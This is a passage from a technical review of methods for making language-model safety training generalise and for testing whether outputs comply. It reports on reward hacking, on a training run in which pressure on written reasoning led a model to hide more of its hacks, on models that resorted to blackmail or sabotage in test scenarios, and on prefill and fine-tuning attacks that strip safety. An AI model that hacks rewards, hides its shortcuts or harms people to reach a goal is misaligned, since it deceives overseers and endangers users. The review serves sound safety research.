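A trained behaviour sometimes spreads to other tasks without causing general misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* used reinforcement learning to teach two open-weight models to reward hack, that is, to earn a high score by exploiting flaws in the task. The behaviour carried over only partly to new settings, and the tests found basically no other misalignment. Behaviour can spread much more strongly between similar tasks. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward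 hacking generalises*, training on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacks that did serious harm from 28% to 78%. All of those tasks had a similar structure, so the model could easily have learned one rule that worked on all of them.

### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

The corrected region can also be one part of an output, with the unwanted behaviour in another part. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. One small Google training run, which was not part of any production model, put direct pressure on this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

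During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model writing less about the hacks it mentioned, rather than from it mentioning fewer hacks.

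In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the frequency of hacking terms stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the additional hacks, since reinforcement learning can produce those on its own. A penalty that depends only on the reasoning cannot distinguish the rule "take no shortcuts" from the rule "write nothing about shortcuts". Learning the second rule also makes violations harder to find, which does not happen in the two-rule toy model.

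### Safety training that spreads

The same generalisation can also help developers. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of the harmful requests in their tests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal activity. They removed any examples that also involved weapons from the harassment data, and any that also involved misinformation from the illegal activity data, so that they could test each fine-tuned model on the category excluded from its training data.

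All the narrowly trained models became much safer, both in general and in the category they had never seen. Even the worst gave about 56 percentage points fewer harmful responses than the original, though more than a third of its responses were still harmful. Models trained on a broad mix of categories did better. A model could score well here just by refusing harmful requests in general, which it can do by changing little beyond its opening words. However, Del Pinal and colleagues found signs of a more specific change. They had written the safe answers to follow one of four ethical outlooks, and in most cases the models later expressed the matching outlook on unrelated moral questions.

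In the largest test of this kind, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). The model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations than one given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. When all the added conversations were about health, the model also improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. These improvements are harder to explain by refusals, because the training rewarded useful answers and the evaluations covered many kinds of behaviour.

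Training close to the misbehaviour is not always the best way to remove it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios where they acted on their own using software tools. Nearly all of their safety training had been ordinary chat without tools, and good behaviour in chat had not carried over well enough to these scenarios.

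Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in each of which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on new responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. Three million tokens of conversations much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well as the 85 million. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios much like the test brought little improvement outside that test.

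This is the two-rule problem in a real system. An example in which the assistant declines to blackmail someone fits both "do not blackmail in scenarios like this" and "do not harm people to reach a goal". Explaining the reasons for declining favours the general rule. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. A local correction that only replaces a few forbidden tokens includes no reasons, so it has no comparable way to favour the general rule.

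These studies all trained on whole responses rather than using a loss restricted to one-edit neighbourhoods. Whole responses give the network more information about what the corrected examples have in common. The closest evidence for a local loss is still the GPT-2 experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, in which penalising listed words also reduced toxicity that the list did not cover.

The intended effects of training can also spread only weakly to other situations, or have little to do with the content of the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested how adding documents about AI behaviour between pretraining and the later stages of training affected a model the size of o4-mini. The documents made no detectable difference on tasks where the model acted as an agent. In conversation, documents about aligned AI and documents about misaligned AI improved the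 model's behaviour by similar amounts. Additional reinforcement learning mattered more than either kind of document in every test that differed from the training data.

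## Widening the corrected region: later positions, larger edits and resampling

Corrections can also fail to spread to later parts of a response. Safety training usually works on whole responses but mainly changes their first few tokens. A model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it. Developers can widen the correction by training on responses that have already gone wrong, by comparing outputs that differ in more than one token, or by enforcing the rule while the model writes.

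### A change confined to the opening

Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests. At each token of every answer, they computed the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of a safety-trained chat model and its base model. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5.

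This profile doesn't require faulty training. Suppose that a base version of the twenty-choice model violates the constraint half the time, and that training cuts the weight of the small mode to 1% and changes nothing else. Along an output of all "yes" choices, the two models compare as follows:

| Position | Probability of "yes", base | Probability of "yes", trained | KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
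| 1 | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.195 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.948 | 0.756 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.000005 |

After three or four "yes" choices, both models are almost certainly in the small mode, which has the same contents in both. Training that reached such a target perfectly would therefore look shallow. Such training is enough for per-prompt compliance, but compliance from every opening also requires changing what follows a bad opening.

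### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues tried to bring about that deeper change in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the model to write the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. In half of the cases k was zero, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss was

0.2 × E[−log q(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] + 0.8 × E[−log q(y′ | x′)]

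where q is the model, x a harmful request, h the harmful answer and r the refusal. The second term keeps the model useful by training it to repeat its original responses y′ to ordinary requests x′.

The resulting examples switch abruptly from instructions to a refusal, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. Human annotators are unlikely to write such text, and a safety-trained model would almost never sample it. So recovery training is deliberately off-policy and provides the contexts that on-policy training misses.

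| Harmful tokens at the start of the response | Harmful completions before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. All the openings in the table are within the range of lengths used in training, so these results do not show recovery from longer ones. The benefit was smaller against other kinds of attack. The success rate of automatically optimised adversarial prompts fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark, but only from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.

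### Why training leaves later positions alone

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow training to a lack of contexts in which a response has already started badly. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues instead attribute it to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction a response has already taken, to the point where the next token is nearly certain. They argue that training has little effect on such tokens.

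A language model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The argument then has four steps:

1. Assume that, beyond some position, the base model gives the next token of the response a probability above 1 − ε.
2. The slope of pᵢ with respect to its own logit is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and with respect to any other logit zⱼ it is −pᵢpⱼ. If one probability is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, all these slopes are close to 0, and their squares add up to less than 2ε.
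3. The parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits. If C bounds how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, the slopes of the probabilities with respect to the parameters have a total size of at most C√(2ε).
4. The loss for a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so its gradient is at most C√(2ε) / (1 − ε).

Late tokens therefore contribute little to an update, and an update driven by early tokens hardly changes the late ones. Lyu and colleagues extend the result to many steps of gradient descent, for fine-tuning on refusals and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. However, their theorem requires a learning rate so small that the parameters move only a short distance in total, which limits what it implies about long training runs.

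They also measured how predictable real responses are. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and levelled off at around 0.5, in both refusals and harmful answers. They present this as a soft version of the assumption and note that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work.

At a probability of 0.5, though, the bound in step 4 is 2C, so it doesn't guarantee any weakening. The remaining signal can be calculated exactly. If the correct token has probability p, the slope of log p is 1 − p with respect to that token's logit, and minus the probability of each other token with respect to that other token's logit. The combined size of these slopes is between 1 − p and 1.41 × (1 − p). A token with probability 0.99 therefore gives a signal of about 0.01, one with probability 0.5 gives 0.5 to 0.71, and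 a very surprising token gives 1 to 1.41. So the measured probabilities can explain why the signal is weaker at later positions, but not why it nearly disappears.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, attributes shallow alignment to the training objective. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. When training minimises expected harm on the model's own samples, the gradient at position t is the covariance between hₜ and the gradient of the log-probability of token t. Once the earlier tokens have determined whether the response is harmful, hₜ is the same for every possible token t, so the gradient at that position is zero.

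The variance of hₜ at each position, given the earlier tokens, measures how much the token at that position still affects harm. Averaging these variances over contexts and adding them up over positions gives the total variance of harm. In the original twenty-choice model, if a violation counts as harm, the first choice accounts for 14% of the total, the second for 56% and the third for 16%. The first four together account for 95%.

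Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep safety training, however well the optimiser works. This is right for the toy model, where the best solution is shallow, but too strong for language models. The gradient is exactly zero only if a harmful opening makes harm certain, and harm is not certain if the model sometimes breaks off after such an opening. Young's analysis of the final model also assumes that each position has its own parameters, whereas a neural network shares parameters across positions.

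*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a practical reason for doubt. Presenting DPO's training pairs in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, so the order of training made a large difference to depth. This is not quite a counterexample to Young's theorem, which concerns the model's own samples, because DPO here used stored harmful responses.

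Young's remedy is to penalise the model when it fails to start a recovery after a harmful opening. After the point where harm is already determined, the optimal model under this penalty adds a fixed amount β to the log-odds of a recovery token such as "Sorry". If the base model gives such tokens a probability of 0.001, a β of 5 raises it to 0.13 and a β of 10 raises it to 0.96. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples push the model in a similar way.

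Bach and colleagues blame position itself, arguing that later tokens depend on longer computations, which dilute the gradient, and that early tokens matter more because they influence everything that follows. The first argument is doubtful for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because the loss at every position reaches the parameters through the same number of layers.

Their main evidence is a count of base-favoured tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the safety-trained one. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 at early positions and about 35 at later ones. In harmless contexts they counted about 30 and 25. But any two different distributions must have some such tokens, since the probabilities in each add up to 1. Most of the tokens they counted were punctuation, formatting and common words, so a high count does not by itself mean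 that safety training was incomplete.

Bach and colleagues did turn the idea into an effective training method, which lowers the logits of the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts. Before and after this training, attacks that supply a harmful opening succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
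| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues' recovery training did almost as well, at 0.8%. This is evidence that late positions are not inherently hard to train. An ordinary loss and 256 harmful requests were enough, presumably because a refusal is a surprising continuation of a harmful answer, which produces a strong gradient. The result fits the accounts based on missing contexts, predictable tokens and settled outcomes, which may all be partly right. A failure to recognise harm is a less likely cause, because *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless text become easier to tell apart from a model's internal state deeper into a response, at least when that state is read at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

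### Responses that turn harmful part-way through

A model's tendency to continue what it has begun is not limited to openings. Lyu and colleagues found that even after a long stretch of refusal, a response displaced into harmful text often continues in that direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and measured how often it failed to return to a refusal:

| Training | Displaced at the start, by 25 tokens | By 100 tokens | Displaced later, by 25 tokens | By 100 tokens |
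|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from later positions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training the model to recover from a bad start only partly helped it recover at later positions. Training at later positions largely closed that gap and made recovery at the start only slightly worse, though the effect was larger in Gemma-2-9B, where failures after a 25-token displacement at the start rose from 7.1% to 13.8%. Both kinds of recovery training used 50-token displacements, so the 100-token columns show results for a longer displacement than the model was trained on.

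The measure favours recovery training. A response counts as recovered if a stock refusal phrase appears within the next 50 tokens, even if the rest of the text is harmful, and the training examples teach the model to write such phrases.

Researchers have since applied recovery to other parts of a response. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models that reason in writing to recover when their own reasoning has become unsafe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before it commits to a decision. The divergence between the safety-trained and untrained models then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, but fades afterwards. The response still has a decisive point, though it is better placed.

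A method that corrects only selected tokens can also fail if it selects them from the wrong contexts. *SafeSteer* (2026) trains on the tokens it identifies as most relevant to safety. When it searched for them in responses from the original model, without steering towards safety, it picked out mostly line breaks. The success rate of attacks on the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct then rose from 1.0% to 75.0%.

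### The cost of editing several positions

Another way to widen the region is to score edits of b positions at once instead of one. An output of n tokens, with a vocabulary of V, has

C(n, b) × (V − 1)ᵇ

sequences that differ from it in exactly b positions. C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose the positions, and each chosen position has V − 1 other tokens to try. For a length of 20 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the numbers are:

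| Positions edited | Ways to choose them | Sequences to score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 190 | 475 billion |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 4 | 4,845 | 3.0 × 10²² |
| 9 | 167,960 | 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ |

A computer that scored a million sequences a second would finish the single edits in one second, the double edits in five and a half days and the triple edits in about 4,500 years. Restricting the edits to neighbouring positions barely helps, because most of the growth comes from the size of the vocabulary. Trying only ten alternatives at each position reduces the triple edits to 1.14 million, but leaves all the other alternatives untested.

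Larger edits help in principle because larger blocks never lower statistical efficiency, and masks that leave few tokens visible restore the signal about mode weights. But a modest increase in edit size may achieve nothing. In the twenty-choice model, all 190 double edits of a typical compliant output still comply, and a violating output with nineteen "yes" choices is nine edits from compliance. With only two possible tokens at each position, nine edits give 167,960 sequences, but a real vocabulary gives too many to score exhaustively.

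A practical method must therefore score only a few large edits rather than all of them. An autoregressive model can produce these edits by writing a new continuation from any point, which takes little more compute than ordinary generation. Another model can also generate them.

### Minimally revised pairs

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLAIR, a method that samples a response from the model in training and has a stronger model improve it with as few changes as possible. The original and the revision then form a preference pair, with the revision preferred.

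Small changes make it clearer what the model should learn. If two responses are identical up to position t, their log-probabilities up to that point are equal and cancel out of the comparison. Training then acts only on the changed token and what follows it. If the responses differ in many ways, the model may learn from irrelevant differences such as length or tone.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues created four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts, using GPT-4 Turbo as reviser or judge. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set with several objectives and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, where it had scored 41.45% before this training.

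| How they made the pairs | Shared tokens | Average edit distance, in characters | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the model's response | 43% | 1,108 | 0.55 points | 7.65 points |
| Judge chooses between two of its responses | 39% | 1,258 | 4.00 points | 4.65 points |
| Judge chooses between other models' responses | 18% | 1,203 | 1.10 points | 2.70 points |
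| Stronger model writes a new response | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 points | 2.45 points |

The revised pairs did best, but only with the right objective. The best one for them was APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. DPO only widens the gap between the two probabilities, so both can rise or both can fall. The gains are somewhat overstated because each is from the best of 18 checkpoints in a training run. Averaged over the checkpoints, revised pairs with APO-zero gained 2.93 points. On a second benchmark, scored by a language model, pairs that a judge chose from the model's own responses did better than revised pairs.

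These "minimal" revisions changed more than a thousand characters on average, so they reach far beyond a one-edit neighbourhood. Each pair requires one call to the stronger model, and training needs scores for only two responses. But each pair tests only one alternative, and the quality of the correction depends on the reviser. The experiment also aimed at clarity, correctness and engagement, not safety. A small revision can remove a slur from a sentence, but turning weapon instructions into a safe answer would usually mean replacing nearly all the text.

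Later analysis identified a risk in making the two responses very similar. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call it gradient entanglement. Let a be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and b that of the dispreferred one. A small step of size ε that widens the gap between them changes the two log-probabilities by

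ε × (a · a − a · b) and ε × (a · b − b · b)

This is the same dot-product effect that spreads a correction to other contexts. Suppose a has length 1, b has length 1.5, and their cosine similarity is 0.9. The preferred response's log-probability then falls by 0.35ε and the dispreferred one's by 0.9ε. The gap widens as intended, but the model becomes less likely to write the preferred response. Responses that share many tokens tend to have similar gradients, so this may partly explain why DPO gained so little from revised pairs.

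Widening the gap does not guarantee that the model will prefer the revision either. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that the original responses were still more probable than their revisions after training on revised pairs, because they had been much more probable to begin with.

### Locally constrained resampling

Locally constrained resampling enforces the rule on each output without changing the model's parameters. The usual method blocks, at every step, each token that would make compliance impossible. This guarantees compliance but distorts the distribution, as an example from Ahmed and colleagues shows. A model writes one of eight equally likely sentences, in which Adam or Poorva loves or hates dogs or cats. The rule is that a sentence about Adam must be "Adam loves cats". Five sentences comply, so each should have a probability of one fifth. But with tokens blocked, the model still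 starts half its sentences with "Adam", so it writes "Adam loves cats" half the time.

Blocking causes a similar distortion in the twenty-choice model. Outputs on their way to the small mode reach ten "yes" choices, and every later choice must then be "no". About 1% of all outputs therefore contain exactly ten "yes" choices, whereas the original model almost never produces such outputs.

Ahmed and colleagues' method uses the local distribution q_y from the pseudo-semantic loss:

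1. Sample an output y from the model.
2. Compute the one-token conditionals around y, which define q_y.
3. Use a logical circuit to condition q_y on the constraint, and draw a compliant output z from the result.
4. Give z the weight p(z) × q_z(y) / [p(y) × q_y(z | C)].
5. Repeat these steps to get several candidates, and return one of them at random with probability proportional to its weight.

The factor p(z) in the weight favours outputs that are probable under the model. The denominator is the probability of drawing y and then z, so dividing by it corrects for candidates that the procedure produces too often. The remaining factor, q_z(y), accounts for the many different samples that could have led to the same z.

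Ahmed and colleagues prove that every returned output satisfies the constraint. This follows from step 3, regardless of the quality of the local distribution. Since a tokeniser can split the same word in several ways, the method also converts each candidate to its standard tokenisation and gives it zero weight if that version violates the constraint.

The returned outputs only approximately follow the original model's distribution conditioned on the constraint. Their distribution approaches it as the number of candidates grows, but Ahmed and colleagues used five candidates per output and at most 20 new tokens in their toxicity experiment.

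Five samples are enough in the twenty-choice model. A sample from the large mode leads to a candidate with a weight close to 1, while a sample with nineteen "yes" choices usually leads to one with ten "yes" choices and a weight of about 10⁻²⁴. The method therefore returns such a low-weight candidate only if all five samples come from the small mode, which happens once in ten billion runs. The method avoids the mode blindness of the training loss because its weights use the model's probabilities for complete outputs.

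If the rule is reversed, an output must have more than ten "yes" choices. In 95% of cases, all five samples come from the large mode, and the method usually returns an output with exactly eleven. Only about one in four million of the model's compliant outputs has exactly eleven. The output is still guaranteed to comply, but the distribution is almost entirely wrong.

When violations are rare, a simpler option is to discard any violating output and sample again. Under the original rule, this gives exactly the right distribution and takes 1.01 samples on average. Locally constrained resampling is more useful when compliance is rare, but its distribution is also least reliable then.

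The full calculation also takes a lot of computation. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it requires scoring a million edited copies around y and another million around z. With five candidates, a single output requires ten million. In the toxicity experiment, Ahmed and colleagues again had to restrict the calculation to the most probable tokens.

On the Warcraft maps, the share of valid paths rose from 76.6% to 100%, as the theorem requires. The share of minimum-cost paths, which the constraint does not guarantee, rose from 62.0% to 78.1%, compared with 69.1% from drawing many unconstrained samples and resampling from them. Llama-3-8B with the method solved every Sudoku in the test, while GPT-4o mini solved 40.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 31.0%. But each puzzle has only one solution, so any output that satisfies the constraint is correct, and the perfect score does not show how well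 the method preserves a distribution.

### A guarantee at generation time and a trained property

In the toxicity experiment, Ahmed and colleagues barred a list of offensive words from Llama-3-8B's output and measured how often at least one of several continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic. The rate was 38.3% without the rule, 32.4% with ordinary blocking and 28.0% with locally constrained resampling. Every output in the last group complied with the word list, so even full compliance did not prevent much of the toxicity that the rule was meant to stop.

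A guarantee enforced at generation time holds for any prompt and any mode weights, even after a bad opening, as long as compliance is still possible. But it depends on the sampling procedure, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the guarantee. The procedure also requires extra computation for every output.

A property trained into a model requires no extra computation during generation and can extend beyond the stated rule. For example, the pseudo-semantic loss made GPT-2 less toxic in ways the loss's word list did not cover. But a trained property is not guaranteed to hold, and further training can remove it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The largest changes were in the first few tokens, where the original safety training had also had most of its effect.

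They then tried a loss that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens. After full fine-tuning on the same harmful examples, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the standard loss. The model could still learn harmless tasks almost as well as before. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can impose this loss on them, but not on people who download a model and train it themselves.

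## Testing whether the whole output distribution complies

A low training loss does not show that a model follows a rule. The evidence needed depends on which of the five meanings of "globally" the developer has in mind.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The violation probability on one prompt is below a threshold | Too many violations in fresh samples | Few or none in enough fresh samples |
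| The same holds across prompts | Prompts that fail | A random sample of prompts, for averages and shares but not for the worst prompt |
| No single violating output is more probable than some level | One such output | Enough samples without one |
| The model complies from every opening | One opening that often leads to a violation | Tests of many openings, for those openings only |
| The model is close to the target distribution | A large estimated divergence | A small one |

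### No violations in n samples

Suppose that a model violates the rule on some prompt with probability v, and a tester draws n independent answers. As before, the probability that none of them violates is (1 − v)ⁿ, or about e^(−nv) when v is small. If no violation turns up, the tester can reject, with 95% confidence, every v for which this probability is below 5%. Setting e^(−nv) = 0.05 gives nv = log 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound is

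v ≤ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Establishing a bound of one in a million requires three million answers to the same prompt, all compliant. A single violation among them raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The model has a fair chance of passing only if its true violation rate is well below the bound. If the true rate is one in two million, three million answers will all comply only 22% of the time.

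Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also check how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. For a language model, the equivalent is checking how reliably the classifier that labels the answers detects violations. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The test requires samples that were not used to train or select the model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 samples each and keeps one that shows no violations. If every version has a violation rate of 0.3%, each has only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing the chosen version on 1,000 new samples brings the chance of a false pass back to 5%. Reusing training samples is even less reliable, because the updates made the violations in those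 samples improbable, whether or not they reduced others.

Training on a measure can also make it less reliable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trained models not to reveal a password, using a score that depended only on the first token of the reply. A model could have improved its score by leaking the password later in the reply, so they also sampled 8,064 longer replies from each four-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first token. The trained models did not leak it in any reply, which by the rule of three puts their average leak rate on those prompts below 0.04%.

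### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Many safety tests take one answer per prompt, often by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Angell and colleagues compared this with repeated sampling. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. They used an automated judge to classify the answers as harmful or not.

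| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a request if even one of 10,000 answers is harmful, so it doesn't give violation probabilities. It shows that a harmless greedy answer is very weak evidence of per-prompt compliance. Model rankings can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

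Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, which matter more as samples accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. But only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had a flagged answer, so if the judge's error rate is the same for all models, it can't be much above one in 50,000. That is far too low to account for Llama's 74%. However, the error rate could vary with how a model refuses.

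If none of 10,000 sampled answers to a request is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of harmful answers to that request. Lowering the bound to one in a million by direct sampling would take 300 times as many answers per request.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate small probabilities with far fewer samples. Let q be the model under test. The tester draws answers from a second model r, the proposal, which violates the rule more often. Each violation y then counts as q(y)/r(y) instead of 1, and the average over all samples, with compliant answers counting as 0, estimates q's violation probability. This works because

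Σ r(y) × [q(y) / r(y)] = Σ q(y)

where both sums run over the violating outputs.

Suppose training has cut the weight of the small mode in the twenty-choice model to 0.0001, and the proposal has the same two modes with equal weights. About 500 of 1,000 proposal samples violate the constraint, and nearly all of these count as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 0.0001, with a relative standard error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need about ten million samples to be as precise.

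The method requires the proposal to be able to produce every output that the tested model can, a condition called shared support. If the proposal never produces some kind of violation, the estimate excludes that kind no matter how many samples the tester draws.

Shared support is not enough in practice. Suppose the tested model has a second violating mode with probability 0.001, which the proposal visits once in a million samples. In 999 out of 1,000 runs, a thousand samples miss this mode, and the estimate is 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.0011. These samples don't reveal the error, because the violations that do appear have nearly equal weights and the standard error looks small. In the remaining run, one sample has a weight of 1,000 and the estimate is about 1. The method is unbiased because the estimates average to the true probability, but almost no single run is close to it.

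Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples per request with direct estimates from 10,000. The two mostly agreed, and they report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times. But they excluded requests for which direct sampling had found no violation, so the comparison leaves out the rarest violations, where the method would be most useful. Some estimates are far too small to check by direct sampling. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a violation was 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Zero cannot be exactly right for a model that gives every output some probability, and Qwen2.5-7B's estimate for one paraphrase of the same question was 14%.

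Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the same failure in a related problem, estimating how often a random prompt makes a particular rare token the model's top prediction. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no prompts that trigger them, and importance sampling then returns exactly zero. Their alternative works on the model's internal activations and approaches the rare event in stages. If one sample in ten passes each of six stages, for instance, the estimate is one in a million. In small transformers, this method often beat the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that may be useful in a safety test.

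### Failures that an average hides

Most safety claims cover many prompts, and a good average can hide bad failures on some of them. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) study this problem in fine-tuning, which can erode earlier safety training. For each prompt in a set paired with safe responses, they define degradation as the drop in the safe response's log-probability since fine-tuning began.

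Even if a developer keeps the average degradation below 0.1, the safe response could degrade by nearly 2 on 5% of prompts, provided the other prompts don't change. This would make it about seven times less probable on those 5%. In general, an average of μ allows almost a share μ/τ of prompts to degrade by more than τ. If improvements count towards the average, this limit no longer holds. For example, when 90% of prompts improve by 1 and 10% worsen by 9, the average is zero.

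Entesari and Fazlyab instead use a chance constraint, which requires that at most a share α of the examples degrade by more than τ. In their main experiments α is 5% and τ is 0.1, so a safe response may lose about 10% of its probability before it counts as a failure. The number of failures changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They therefore replace each failure with a ramp,

max(1 + β(d − τ), 0)

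where d is the degradation and β sets the steepness. The ramp is at least 1 for every failure, so if its average is at most α, the share of failures is too. Each update follows the ordinary fine-tuning gradient unless that would break the constraint, and then makes the smallest correction that avoids it. (Training estimates these quantities from small batches, so violations can still slip through.)

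The paper sets β = 10, which makes the ramp 10 × max(d, 0). The method then limits the average worsening to 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This limit on the average is strict enough to keep the share of failures at or below 5%.

They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful answers, and then tested them on 700 held-out harmful prompts. With sentiment classification as the ordinary task, these shares of the prompts received a harmful answer:

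| Model | Before this fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept harm at its earlier level and lowered accuracy on the task by one to two percentage points. It reduced accuracy more on school maths, where Qwen-3.5-4B rose from 17.0% to 26.7% with the constraint and to 63.3% without it.

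The method preserves a model's existing safety, which was low in these experiments. It constrains the probability of stored safe responses, not the model's own outputs, so it doesn't bound the probability of a violation for any prompt. For future work, Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a version that scores the model's own outputs.

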